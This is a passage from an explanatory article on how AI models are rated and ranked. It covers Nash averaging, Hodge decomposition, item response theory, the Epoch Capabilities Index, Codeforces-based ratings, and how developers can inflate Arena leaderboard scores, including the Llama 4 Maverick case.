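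In the cycle of three, the team gives each model a weight of one third. When a copy of C joins, A and B keep their thirds, and C and its copy share the remaining third. Every model has a rating of zero before and after the copy joins, which is correct because none of them is best.

Nash averaging has drawbacks too. When results are perfectly transitive, the team consists of the top model alone, so every model is rated only on its results against that model. The top model is the kind of anchor that worked worst in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. Ratings can also change abruptly. When Balduzzi and colleagues gradually add a hierarchy to a cycle of three models, all three remain tied until the hierarchy is half as strong as the cycle, and then one drops by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points.

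The method can also weight tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. Earlier results had suggested that the best programs outperformed humans, but Nash averaging ranked humans level with them because it gave weight to games that were hard for the programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a method may judge players on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. The method also doesn't let evaluators give important tasks more weight.

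*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models with a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model. The first player scores when the prompt separates the two models, and the king and rebel each score when their model's answer wins. The rebel is penalised for choosing the same model as the king. The researchers also changed the rule for choosing between equilibria so that copies share their weight.

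They tested 17 language models on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The new method ranked most models the same as Elo did and moved the rest by only one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank fell a long way with 250 extra prompts, but it was still first under the new method with 500 extra. Gemini may have ranked first partly because it favoured its own answers as the judge, but the contrast between the methods doesn't depend on whether it deserved first place.

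Whether a rating should ignore repeated prompts depends on why they are there. If an attacker added them, it should ignore them. If thousands of users want help with the same task, the repetition reflects what people need, and an average over users' requests should count it. Repeated models are different, because a second version of an opponent adds no information about what users want.

Liu and colleagues' method needs a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt, which an LLM judge can supply but Arena's voters cannot. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes another method that is unaffected by copies and, as Liu and colleagues note, avoids choosing between equilibria.

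### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Another approach keeps the ordinary ratings and separately reports what they leave out. It uses the Hodge decomposition, which splits the leads between all pairs of models into a ranking part, calculated from each model's average lead over the pool, and a cyclic part, which is the remainder. The table applies it to Xing's example, in which the fitted ratings put B above A although A beat B.

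| Pair | Measured lead | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 20 | −13 | 33 |
| B over C | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| C over A | −20 | −53 | 33 |

The cyclic part is the same for each pair and runs from A to B to C and back to A. A leaderboard that published only the ranking part would not show that A beats B.

Balduzzi and colleagues use this split in multidimensional Elo, which gives each model two or more extra numbers besides its rating. With two extra numbers for each model, the formula is:

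P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)))

Here r_A and r_B are the ordinary ratings, and the extra numbers, a₁ and a₂ for A and b₁ and b₂ for B, are the models' coordinates on a plane. Three models with equal ratings, spaced evenly around a circle, form a cycle where each beats the next.

Cycles of this kind exist in the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Ordinary Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo was right in all three. However, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, people can still manipulate multidimensional Elo ratings by adding copies.

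With little data, a flexible model may mistake noise for a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) reduces this risk by pulling the cyclic part towards zero unless the results clearly support it. The method also estimates the probability that a consistent ranking exists, and it can rank competitors in groups when the data don't justify a finer order. The paper applies it to dominance contests between animals, not to AI models.

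### Why simple ratings can still predict well

A model of votes can be wrong in detail and still predict better than a more realistic one. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, from chess and tennis to Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. For Arena the p-value was 0.001, so results like these would be very unlikely if the model were exactly true. They then used several rating methods to predict each result from the earlier ones. The table gives the average prediction error for three of the datasets. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693.

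| Data | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

The researchers attribute Elo's success to scarce data. The tennis players averaged about 50 matches each, too few to learn how each one does against particular opponents, so Elo, which gives each player a single number, made fewer mistakes. The more complex methods did better on Hearthstone, which had much more data.

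Scarce data is a less convincing explanation for why the more complex methods failed to improve on Elo for Arena. Arena had about 180 votes for every possible pair of models, almost the same as the 178 games per pair for Hearthstone, so these methods should have found any cycles as strong as Hearthstone's. Their failure suggests that cycles among language models were weak, at least in those votes. Using other methods, Bakshi and colleagues similarly found that allowing for cycles barely improved predictions of unseen Arena votes.

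A rating method can predict well on average and still put some pairs in the wrong order. Tang, Wang and Jin found that methods that predicted better usually ranked better, but they warn that Elo can fail to give a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the true results are transitive. In the earlier example with 90 A–B matches, the fit gives A a 75% chance against B, close to the true 80%, but picks the wrong favourite in both of the other pairs. Those mistakes would have little effect on an average over all matches, because most of the matches are between A and B.

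Someone choosing between two particular models should therefore check their direct results as well as their ratings. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, the ratings implied a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 decisive votes between them.

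## Do ratings computed from scores avoid these problems?

A program that checks a number against an answer key gives the same mark however long or friendly the answer is, and whichever company made the model. This removes position bias, self-preference and rising standards from the marking. Every model can also answer the same questions, whereas on Arena different pairs of models get different prompts.

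Someone still has to select the questions, decide how many attempts each model gets and choose a formula for turning marks into ratings. Programming contests offer a way to measure how much these choices matter, because programs mark the answers and developers report the results as Elo ratings.

### A model among human contestants

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives each regular contestant an Elo rating. Contestants write programs to solve set problems, and the site runs the programs on hidden test cases. It ranks contestants by how many problems they solve, with penalties for slow solutions and for wrong submissions before the correct one.

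To rate a language model, researchers give it the problems from a past contest and work out where it would have finished. They then find the rating that best fits that place. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, use this equation, where r is the model's rating and rᵢ is the rating of contestant i:

place = sum over all contestants of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Each term is the chance that one contestant beats the model, so the sum is the number of people expected to finish ahead of it. Strictly, the model's place is that number plus one, but this makes little difference in a large contest. A higher r makes every term smaller, so a computer can find the right value by guessing and adjusting up or down. If 1,000 contestants all had ratings of 1500, a model in 240th place would get 1700 and a model in 360th place would get 1600.

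These ratings can vary greatly for the same model. DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029 for its R1 model, but a later report gave 1,530 for the same version. Between two players, a gap that large would give the higher-rated one a 95% chance of winning. Zheng and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they measured three factors that could produce a similar gap.

The researchers collected 37 contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems. Codeforces keeps its full test cases secret, so they had language models write most of the test inputs and ran official solutions to get the correct outputs. This produced 13,691 test cases. Where a problem had several valid answers, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program to check them. Gaps in these tests could let faulty programs pass, which would raise the ratings. The experiments used five models and only eight of the contests,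 two from each of the site's four divisions.

### Submission order, contest and luck

In the first experiment, each model wrote several programs for each problem, and the researchers compared two orders of submission. The best order put a correct program first, which avoided any penalty for wrong submissions, while the worst put all the wrong programs before it. The largest difference between the two orders was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in one contest.

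The typical difference was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1 it averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 points with nine, since more programs allow more failures. Both orders are also extremes, and a model that submitted its programs in the order it wrote them would usually fall between them.

The choice of contest had a larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 1,122 points lower in Division 4, the easiest, than in Division 2 (948 compared with 2070). Kimi K2 averaged 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4. If the Elo formula held exactly, each model would get about the same rating in every division, however strong the other contestants were.

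One possible reason for the low ratings in easy contests is that a single mistake there can lower a model's rank so much. If 10,000 contestants all have ratings of 1000, a model rated 2070 should finish about 21st. But if it fails one problem that 500 people solve, it may finish around 500th, which corresponds to a rating of only 1511.

A single problem can also decide the result of a hard contest. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its two ratings differed by 1348 points. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 in Division 1, but the spread that Zheng and colleagues report implies ratings of about 1098 in one contest and 3010 in the other. With only two contests per division, some of the difference between divisions is probably luck.

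In the third experiment, each model attempted the same eight contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating fell from 1832 in the first run to 1483 in the third, while DeepSeek v3.1's rose from 1365 to 1580. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. It consistently ranked first of these three models, but the ratings did not reliably order the other two.

Averaging over all 37 contests instead of eight would roughly halve this kind of noise, if the contests are similar. It would not correct for a difference in divisions or submission order between two evaluations, so the researchers recommend keeping both the same, as well as running each model several times.

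### Which models and questions go into the fit

Item response theory doesn't need human contestants, because it estimates the difficulty of questions from the models' own answers. When models have taken different tests, their ratings therefore depend on which other models are included in the fit.

Suppose model A scores 60% on test X and model B scores 60% on test Y, and neither has taken the other test. Only models that have taken both tests can show which is harder. If those models score 50% on X and 70% on Y, Y appears to be 147 Elo points easier, and A comes out 147 points ahead of B. If a different group of models scores 50% on X and 60% on Y, A's lead is only 70 points. A and B have given the same answers in both cases. (For simplicity, this treats all questions within a test as equally hard.)

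Versions of IRT that estimate how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones can also rate models differently when their scores are equal, as *Position* (2025) points out. Each question then has a slope, a, as well as a difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test has four questions of difficulty 0, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5. Model A gets only the two steep questions right, and model B gets only the two shallow ones right. Both score 50%, but the abilities that best fit their answers are about 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B. On another steep question of the same difficulty, A would have an 85% chance of answering correctly and B a 15% chance.

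The slopes depend on which models are used to fit them. A question gets a steep slope if strong models usually answer it correctly and weak models usually don't. With a different set of models, all four questions might get the same slope, and A and B would then tie.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well such estimates work with the kind of data AI benchmarks produce. The standard methods come from human testing, where many people answer few questions. Benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test takers, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. The researchers simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks, using three versions of IRT and four estimation methods. Classical estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks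 sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few of them or their abilities were far from a bell curve.

Estimates of question difficulty can be very stable when they are based on many models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) randomly split 1,000 open-weight models into two groups of 500 and used each group's answers to estimate the difficulty of MMLU's 14,042 questions. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. This is strong evidence that the estimates don't depend much on which models were sampled, but both groups came from the same population. Different questions might be hard for newer models or models trained for different purposes.

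### One index from many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI uses IRT to combine benchmarks into a single rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same formula with slopes but treats each benchmark as one question, so the formula gives a model's expected score on the whole benchmark. A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. If a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

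Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes are all estimated together, so new results can change a model's rating even if its own scores stay the same, as Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ.

Such changes may be small. An earlier Epoch AI table gave GPT-5 nano 138.8 points at its high setting, and the September 2026 table gave the model 141.1. The earlier score is within the later table's 90% interval of 136.9 to 143.0. The 2.3-point difference could come from new data, changes in method or the model's settings.

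*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the method. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Many comparisons therefore depend on other models to connect the benchmarks, as in the example with tests X and Y. The results remained very similar when the researchers changed how many benchmark scores a model needed to be included.

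They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted numbers accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. This is a good fit, but it was measured on scores that had been used to fit the numbers. Some of the errors were also systematic. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

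The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Near-copies of a benchmark can distort an index, much as near-copies of a model can distort ratings from pairwise comparisons.

Epoch also publishes ratings for separate fields, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The mathematics rating keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit but recalculates each model's capability from mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall rating of 160. The general index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model's skill in that field has little direct effect on its general rating. Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to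 calculate a separate rating for it.

In November 2026 Epoch also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. It can't use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. The results are sensitive to this adjustment, as Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

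The formula for the noise in scores shows how this can happen. At a typical noise level, a perfect score is much more likely for a model with an expected score of 95% than for one with 90%. If Epoch recorded perfect scores as 99.99% instead of 99.9%, this evidence for the higher figure would become about 16 times stronger, even though the model's answers were the same. The old method minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, so such a small change would hardly have mattered.

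Changes in method also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch's September table gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 162. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of the 12-point difference may come from the new method or new data rather than improvements in the model.

### Marks and comparisons for the same answers

Many tasks have no answer key, but a judge can still score each answer separately using a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. These scores again depend on the judge's taste. Whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them in pairs can also affect the ranking.

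*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same answers. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from fields such as biomedical science, finance and accident investigation. Each case describes the evidence available before anyone reached a conclusion, and a model must propose hypotheses worth investigating. Fifteen models did this once in a single pass and once with a set of analytical techniques, which, with a reference answer based on the original expert documents, made 31 entries.

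The same LLM judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, compared the entries in pairs and also marked each one from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria. The two methods gave different ranks to 28 of the 31 entries, including these:

| Entry | Rank from pairs | Rank from marks | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with techniques | 1 | 4 | 4.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single pass | 3 | 6 | 4.61 |
| GPT-5.4, single pass | 5 | 2 | 4.73 |
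| Reference answer | 8 | 1 | 4.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, single pass | 12 | 18 | 4.36 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, single pass | 23 | 13 | 4.46 |
| Kimi K2.5, single pass | 31 | 29 | 4.08 |

The two rankings disagreed less than the figure of 28 suggests. Entries moved by 3.4 places on average, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.89. Strong entries generally stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom.

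Zhong and colleagues also repeated the pairwise comparisons with a second judge, MiMo-V2-Pro, for the 15 single-pass entries and the reference answer. Changing the judge moved these 16 entries by an average of 0.9 places in the overall ranking. Keeping the original judge but switching from pairwise comparisons to marks moved them about twice as far, by 1.75 places.

One likely reason is that the judge gave almost everything a high mark. All 31 averages were between 4.00 and 4.85, so a few hundredths of a point could move an entry several places. Zhong and colleagues report that the spread of the pairwise ratings was 430 to 725 times that of the marks, but this compares two different scales, Elo-style points and marks out of five. Multiplying every mark by 100 would remove most of that difference without making the marks more informative.

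The two methods also combine the criteria differently. In fields that allow several hypotheses, the rubric score averages the quality of the individual hypotheses, then combines that average with marks for the whole set. The pairwise judge considers the same criteria but gives a single verdict, so it can weigh breadth against quality differently in each case.

When experts compared answers in pairs, their ranking was close to the LLM judge's pairwise ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90. This supports the pairwise ranking, but the experts did not score answers individually. Their scores might have produced a different order, so the experiment doesn't show which method better measures the quality of the hypotheses.

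### Tools, tokens and attempts

HypoArena also compares two ways for models to work, using the same cases and judge for both. In the single-pass condition, a model wrote its hypotheses directly. In the other, it could choose from 12 techniques used by intelligence analysts, such as listing competing explanations and testing each against the evidence, and it passed the results of each step on to the next.

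The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 58. In a single pass, Opus was 21 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but with the techniques it was 43 points behind. A model's strength in a single pass hardly predicted whether the techniques would help it. Some models produced many ideas during the intermediate steps but left most of them out of their final answers. The techniques also added steps, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of additional computing.

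Token budgets, which limit how much text a model may produce while reasoning, create a similar difficulty. Ho and colleagues' original scale rated Claude Opus 4 at 2.26 with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 with a budget of 64,000. The ratings are almost equal, but the older model had four times the budget, so they don't show which model would do better with equal budgets.

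The number of attempts can change the gap between models even when a program marks every answer correctly. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose model A solves each problem half the time and model B solves each one 30% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A leads by 147 Elo points. With three attempts, A solves 87.5% of the problems and B solves 66%, and the lead grows to 225 points. In practice, a model often repeats the same mistake, so extra attempts usually help less than this calculation suggests. They help most when a model's attempts differ, so a model with more varied attempts can overtake one that is more likely to succeed on the first try.

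## Can a developer raise a rating without raising capability?

Extra attempts at a problem can raise a model's score. Similarly, a developer can raise a leaderboard rating by entering several variants of a model and publishing only the highest rating, part of which is luck. A developer can also train a model towards whatever the protocol rewards, such as handling the kinds of prompts that Arena's users type or using the tone they like. This gain, unlike the luck, would persist with new voters, but the model may be no better at anything else. Dishonest votes can also raise a rating, whatever the model is like.

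### The best of several variants

As with near-copies of a model, the highest of several measured ratings is probably a lucky one. If the variants are equally good, it is too high on average by:

c × standard error

The standard error is about half the ± figure in a 95% interval. The value of c depends on the number of variants. The table assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent across variants.

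| Equally good variants | c | Average excess if the interval is ±5 | Average excess if it is ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6 points | 11 points |

Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard by seven points in November 2026. Luck on this scale could therefore decide which model ranks first when the top ratings are close, but it could not move an average model to the top.

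Real differences between variants add to the gain. Suppose the interval is ±10 points and the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated of 27 variants will then score about 22 points above the average variant. About four-fifths of that lead reflects a real preference among Arena's voters and would remain if new votes were collected.

### Private testing on Arena

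*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how developers used private testing. The researchers combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They looked for unreleased models by collecting about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them.

The researchers attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images, and none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The battles also happened to come from the months just before that Meta release. The paper discloses that eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

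*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena rejects this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that the rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on this point. Whether smaller developers knew about the option remains in dispute.

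The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objected that the original plot came from bell curves whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. LMArena simulated identical submissions, according to a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*.

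LMArena's figure matches the calculation above for 50 equally good variants and an interval of ±10. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten would require about 65. Measured ratings vary that widely only if the variants really differ or have very few votes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a developer's variants differ, which neither simulation can establish.

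Cohere's researchers also ran a small test on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena was right, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

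LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. How fast depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If luck makes a model's rating 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the site pools old and new votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve the excess, and about 27,000 new votes in total would reduce it to about one point. If the site counted only the new votes, the bias would disappear at once.

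### Unequal numbers of battles

Arena also used some models in battles far more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the highest share of one day's battles for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, but 3.3% for Reka, a small developer. Extra battles narrow a rating's confidence interval, so the rating depends less on luck, but they do not raise it by themselves.

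The researchers were more concerned about access to data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to the model and can train on them. Developers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The developers of 83 models with published weights had together received 29.7%, and those of 41 models classed as fully open source had received 8.9%.

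LMArena objected that a figure of about 9% for open models left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The researchers' figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is over which models to call open.

LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, saying this improved users' experience. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published on 27 May, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and a model in the top ten had a weight of 3. The usual weight after release was 1. By April 2026, Arena typically gave public models equal chances of being shown, but could still favour new or leading ones.

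### When models leave the site

Arena retires models as newer ones arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. LMArena did not dispute these counts in its reply.

Retiring a model can distort the fit if users' prompts later change. On Arena, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

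The researchers simulated the problem with four models and two tasks. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. If both tasks counted equally, B would win 55% of battles against D and lead by 35 Elo points. If D retired before any battles on the second task, B's win rate against it would stay at 90%, a lead of 382 points. In the simulation, most early battles involved the first task and most later ones the second. When D left halfway through the 2,000 battles, A and D ranked lower than when D stayed, and B and C ranked higher.

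In a second simulation, the fit ranked all seven models correctly when every pair could be compared, but put the four weakest in the wrong order when only some pairs could be. If retirements split the models into two groups that had never been compared with each other, the votes could not be used to rate both groups on one scale.

Both simulations show what could go wrong, but neither used Arena's actual schedule of matchups. Arena compares new models with existing ones that have already been compared with older ones, so a complete split seems unlikely.

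Reweighting battles can make a rare pairing count as much as a common one, but it cannot show how a retired model would have handled prompts that users wrote after its retirement. Arena's current claim that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however it chooses the models is therefore too strong.

### Training on Arena's data

Access to old prompts is useful because many recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the set by about 20% on average. In January, users repeated 7.3% of December's prompts word for word.

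To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. The researchers compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

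| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. In Elo terms, the model went from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it, without improving on MMLU.

LMArena replied that this was not a gain on Arena. Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, so the experiment does not show how many points such training would add on Arena itself. The abstract of the later NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the 112% figure and attributes it to Arena-Hard.

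The MMLU result is also limited evidence that the gain was narrow, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a short round of training on conversations would hardly change. The model may have become more helpful in conversation generally, and testing that would require prompts from people who do not use Arena. The experiment does not separate the benefit of seeing similar prompts from the benefit of learning from the answers in the data.

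LMArena does not regard this kind of training as cheating. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes LMArena as saying that if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable if the rating is meant to measure what Arena's users prefer, but weaker if readers take the rating as a measure of general capability.

A score can also reward the wrong behaviour when it doesn't depend on votes. On its leaderboard for agents, Arena used to calculate "Steerability" only from whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. Suppose one agent makes 20 mistakes and fixes 18 when corrected, while another makes two and fixes one. The first scores 90% and the second 50%, although the second needed far fewer corrections. A developer training towards this score would have had no reason to prevent mistakes.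 In September 2026 Arena changed the calculation to include every turn that it could judge.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a model adapted to Arena. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025), offered Maverick for download and reported an Arena score of 1417. It attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

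According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on Arena, or fifth with style control. In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version to Arena. In the released battles, the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons.

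On 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd. Its rating may have fallen less dramatically than its rank, since many models had very similar scores, according to The Decoder. Still, luck from testing 27 variants is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because it would typically add only five to ten points. The two versions behaved differently, and voters liked the downloadable one less.

Meta told The Verge that the model was optimised for chat and was one of various versions the company was trying out, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

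The downloadable version did fairly well on scored tests. It scored 49 on an index of seven tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, just behind GPT-4o with 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of its release. These lists contain different models from Arena's, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but the model's 32nd place on Arena probably understated its ability on such tests.

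Maverick did badly on a test of understanding long stories. With 120,000 tokens of text, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%. Arena's voters could not have discovered this weakness from a single prompt, because the site then limited prompts to 12,000 characters.

None of these test results come from the experimental version. Its high rank shows that Arena's voters liked it much more than the version Meta released, but not whether it was also better at mathematics, programming or anything else. Finding out would require giving both versions the same tests.

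Frick and colleagues' router, which was optimised for votes, also did well on LiveBench, so gains from optimising for votes can carry over to other tests. But the router only chose among existing models, so it could gain by using each one where it was already strong. Training a single model to please voters could change its style without improving its answers.

### What Arena has changed

To prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case, Arena now requires developers who want a score at launch, before their model is generally available, to confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the one they will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena has also made some model names more specific. In December 2025, for example, it renamed "grok-4-fast" as "grok-4-fast-chat" to show which variant it had tested.

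The May 2025 policy explicitly allowed all developers to test several variants, and from June 2025 LMArena promised a public list of retired models. LMArena also began labelling a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the model had 2,000 new votes. The current "preliminary" label applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested.

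These labels warn readers about selection but do not necessarily remove its effect. If Arena pooled 3,000 votes from before release with 2,000 from after it, three-fifths of any amount by which luck had raised the earlier score would remain. Arena can avoid this by discarding the older votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though its changelog gives no reason.

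*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended stricter rules, including that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many private variants each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither rule. Developers can still test several variants, subject to the site's capacity, and withdraw any of them before release. Arena privately sends developers the results, along with conversation data they can use to improve their models.

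## How easily would different votes change the ranking?

Luck affects every rating on a leaderboard, even when a developer entered only one version of a model. If a different few thousand people had voted on Arena last week, every rating would be slightly different, and some models would have swapped places. Evaluators can estimate this effect from the votes they already have.

### The bootstrap

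The usual method, the bootstrap, treats the recorded votes as a stand-in for all the votes that people might have cast. For a leaderboard with 50,000 votes, it has five steps:

1. Draw 50,000 votes at random from the record, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some votes will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to this new set of votes and note every model's rating and rank.
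3. Repeat the first two steps, for example 1,000 times.
4. Sort each model's 1,000 ratings and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range that remains is a 95% confidence interval.
5. Do the same with the ranks to get a range of ranks, and count how often each model came first.

Anyone can do this for past Arena ratings with LMArena's open-source code and published votes.

The uncertainty in the gap between two models' ratings shrinks slowly as votes accumulate. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, describe a voting site for agents that operate a computer. They calculate that if two models are compared only with each other, the 95% interval for the gap between them is at least ±681/√n Elo points after n votes, or at least ±68 points after 100 votes and ±22 after 1,000.

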